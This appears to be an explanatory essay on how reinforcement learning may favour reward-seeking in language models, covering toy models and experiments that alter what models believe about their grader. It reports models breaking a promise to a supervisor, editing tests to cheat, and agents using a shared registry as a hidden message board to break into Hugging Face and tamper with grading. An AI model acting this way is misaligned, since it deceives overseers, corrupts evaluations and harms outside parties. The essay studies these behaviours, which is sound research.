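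Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

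A crude example shows why. Suppose a model can solve each kind of task with a trick that works only there, or can work out what the grader wants, which helps everywhere. Each strategy has a score, and the chance of using the general one is

P(general) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>trick − general</sup>)

The tricks start with a score of 0 and the general strategy with −4, so the model uses the general strategy about 2% of the time. Every 100 attempts at one kind of task add 1 to the score of that task's trick, and every 1,000 attempts at any kind of task add 1 to the score of the general strategy. After 10,000 attempts, the general strategy has a score of 6. With ten kinds of task, each trick has had 1,000 attempts and has a score of 10, so the model still uses the general strategy about 2% of the time. With a hundred kinds, each trick has had only 100 attempts and has a score of 1, so the model uses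 the general strategy 99% of the time.

Real learning is less tidy, partly because a model gets little practice at a strategy it rarely uses. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model that addresses this problem, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it takes over and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

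All of this also applies to general strategies other than reward-seeking. Arithmetic is useful in many tasks, and so is trying to do what the user meant. In *Fitness-Seekers*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would all do about as well as possible in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting may help, in which engineers tell a model during training that a normally unwanted shortcut is acceptable. A model that follows instructions can then take the shortcut without disobeying, so it is at less of a disadvantage compared with one that seeks reward.

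Some evidence suggests that good general traits can spread too. OpenAI researchers found that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved its behaviour on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, got the same result with the open model GPT-OSS-20B after 100 training steps. Its behaviour improved in areas they had not trained it on, and held up better under prompts designed to make it adopt a harmful persona. They found much weaker effects in other models, and attributed this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

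### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on about 9,200 invented documents each, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the style of their code.

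The conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's matters because a model that learned only that the grader liked double quotation marks might conclude that users liked them too, and use them to please the users. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

The team measured the result as a difference in log-odds:

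Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it uses the same style when the grader prefers the alternative. A positive Δ means that the model uses the style more often when the grader prefers it. Log-odds account for the limited room a rate has to move when it is already close to 0 or 1.

They applied this to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies at each stage, one for each combination of three style features, six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late stage in every pairing that included the grader. The gaps in the other pairings changed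 comparatively little, though they should also have changed if the later models had simply absorbed the documents better.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
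|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late model broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any of the documents, so the documents had not taught it to deceive. It became notably honest when it believed the grader valued honesty. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

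Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding problems. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

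This is good evidence that one model became more sensitive to its grader as training went on. It comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on some of them. A blogger reports a failed replication in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) with Olmo 3, an open model that has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That may mean the effect depends on how a model is trained, although Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result can also come from documents that failed to change the model's behaviour.

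The experiment does not test the prediction about variety, either. The late o3 model had received more training than the early one, and nobody varied the range of tasks while holding the amount of training constant. An experimenter could do this by training copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on ten kinds of task and others on a thousand, then measuring Δ in each.

### What stays the same across tasks

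Varied training has something in common with the changing environments that favour learning in animals. If the best action differs from task to task, fixity is low and a habit is often wrong. If a task usually contains clues to what the grader wants, reliability is high. Suppose a habit succeeds in 40% of tasks, while working out what the grader wants succeeds in 80% but takes effort equivalent to 10 percentage points of success. By the earlier inequality, working it out is better, with a net 0.7 against 0.4. But working out what the user wants might succeed in 78% of tasks with the same effort, for a net 0.68. Variety therefore puts the habit at a large disadvantage but gives almost no indication of which of the other two will do better. That depends on how often the grader and the user disagree, which engineers can reduce.

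The variety here is mostly between tasks rather than over time, so it resembles Dridi and Lehmann's many situations more than the flies' alternating fruit. But a strategy such as "find out what will score well" also applies to situations the model has never encountered, unlike the separate responses of Dridi and Lehmann's animal.

Reward-seeking is also nearly the opposite of learning what to want, because the model varies its actions but pursues the thing that stayed constant in training. This fits the main rival view, on which a changing world favours fixed wants and flexible means. The corresponding animal would want fitness itself, and as far as anyone can tell, selection has not produced one. Robson and Robalino attributed this to animals having too few offspring to learn from. A language model, however, can receive many thousands of scores and can be trained on text about how graders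 work. The absence of fitness-seeking animals is therefore weak evidence that training will not produce reward-seeking models.

It is unclear whether a model like the late o3 values the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking. The difference between them is again that between a learned reward and learned value, and the test cannot detect it because both kinds follow the grader while there is one. They could behave very differently once no grader had any influence over them.

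### Copies that share a fate

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. The agents found a software registry that they could all reach and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, cite an independent investigation which found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. The investigators also found that some agents refused to take part, and that some helped others despite having nothing to gain themselves. Brennan and colleagues do not claim to know how the agents acquired these tendencies. They use the case to ask what happens when an environment selects among agents that must choose between finishing a task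 and following a rule of conduct.

In their model, every copy of an agent faces the same choice in each generation. Copies that take the rewarded action reproduce, and the others leave nothing. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. An agent that always does the task has the best chance of success in any one generation, but all its copies die out the first time conduct matters. If a fraction x of the copies do the task and each successful copy leaves two, the population's long-run growth factor per generation is

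2 × x<sup>0.8</sup> × (1 − x)<sup>0.2</sup>

This is highest, at about 1.21, when x = 0.8. At x = 0.5 it is 1, so the population does not grow. A copy that follows the best mixture succeeds 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80% for one that always does the task. A risk that all relatives share changes what selection favours, as with the flies' bad years.

Brennan and colleagues use this to compare ways of settling conflicts between the two objectives. One is to give each a fixed weight, but however large the finite weight on a rule, the agent will probably break it for a valuable enough task. Suppose respecting the rule is worth 5 and the chance of breaking it for a task worth v is 1/(1 + e<sup>5 − v</sup>). If v is 2, the agent breaks the rule about 5% of the time, but if v is 10 it does so more than 99% of the time, even if people never reward breaking it.

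The alternative is for the agent to learn the trade-off in each kind of situation by counting which action people reward, a process called *socialization* in the paper. The agent starts with a count of 1 for each action. After 98 occasions on which people rewarded only good conduct, it chooses the task 1% of the time. If it then moves to a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only finishing the task, it takes 98 occasions to return to 50%. After 998 occasions of good conduct, it would take 998, so longer socialization is harder to reverse. But violations increase well before the agent returns to 50%. In the first case, ten occasions in the sandbox raise them from 1% to 10%. An agent that remembered only its last 100 occasions would lose everything it had learned from people after 100 in the sandbox, however long they had spent teaching it.

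A built-in prohibition avoids this because no later experience can weaken it. Brennan and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of a strong starting belief. It makes most sense when a single violation would be disastrous and the designer is sure of the rule, since the agent cannot unlearn a mistaken one. The choice between innate and learned responses in animals is similar, with fixity playing the role of the designer's confidence.

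The model supports the hopeful reading only in part. The agent learns how to trade off two objectives it already has, so it does not acquire a new one. Its copies also inherit what it has learned, as Ents do and animals generally do not. An agent that matches what people reward will also match their mistakes. If graders reward a convincing falsehood in one case out of ten and cannot tell those cases apart, the fastest-growing population lies in a tenth of all cases. Brennan and colleagues accept that a badly designed environment can socialize an agent towards bad conduct just as effectively. Their experiments with small neural networks suggest that the training target and memory both matter, but do not show that language models learn in the same way.

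A socialized agent and a reward-seeker could behave identically as long as people rewarded good conduct, but they should differ when the reward changes. The socialized agent, which counts its experiences, would drift towards the task over many occasions, while a reward-seeker that recognised the sandbox could switch to it on the first occasion.
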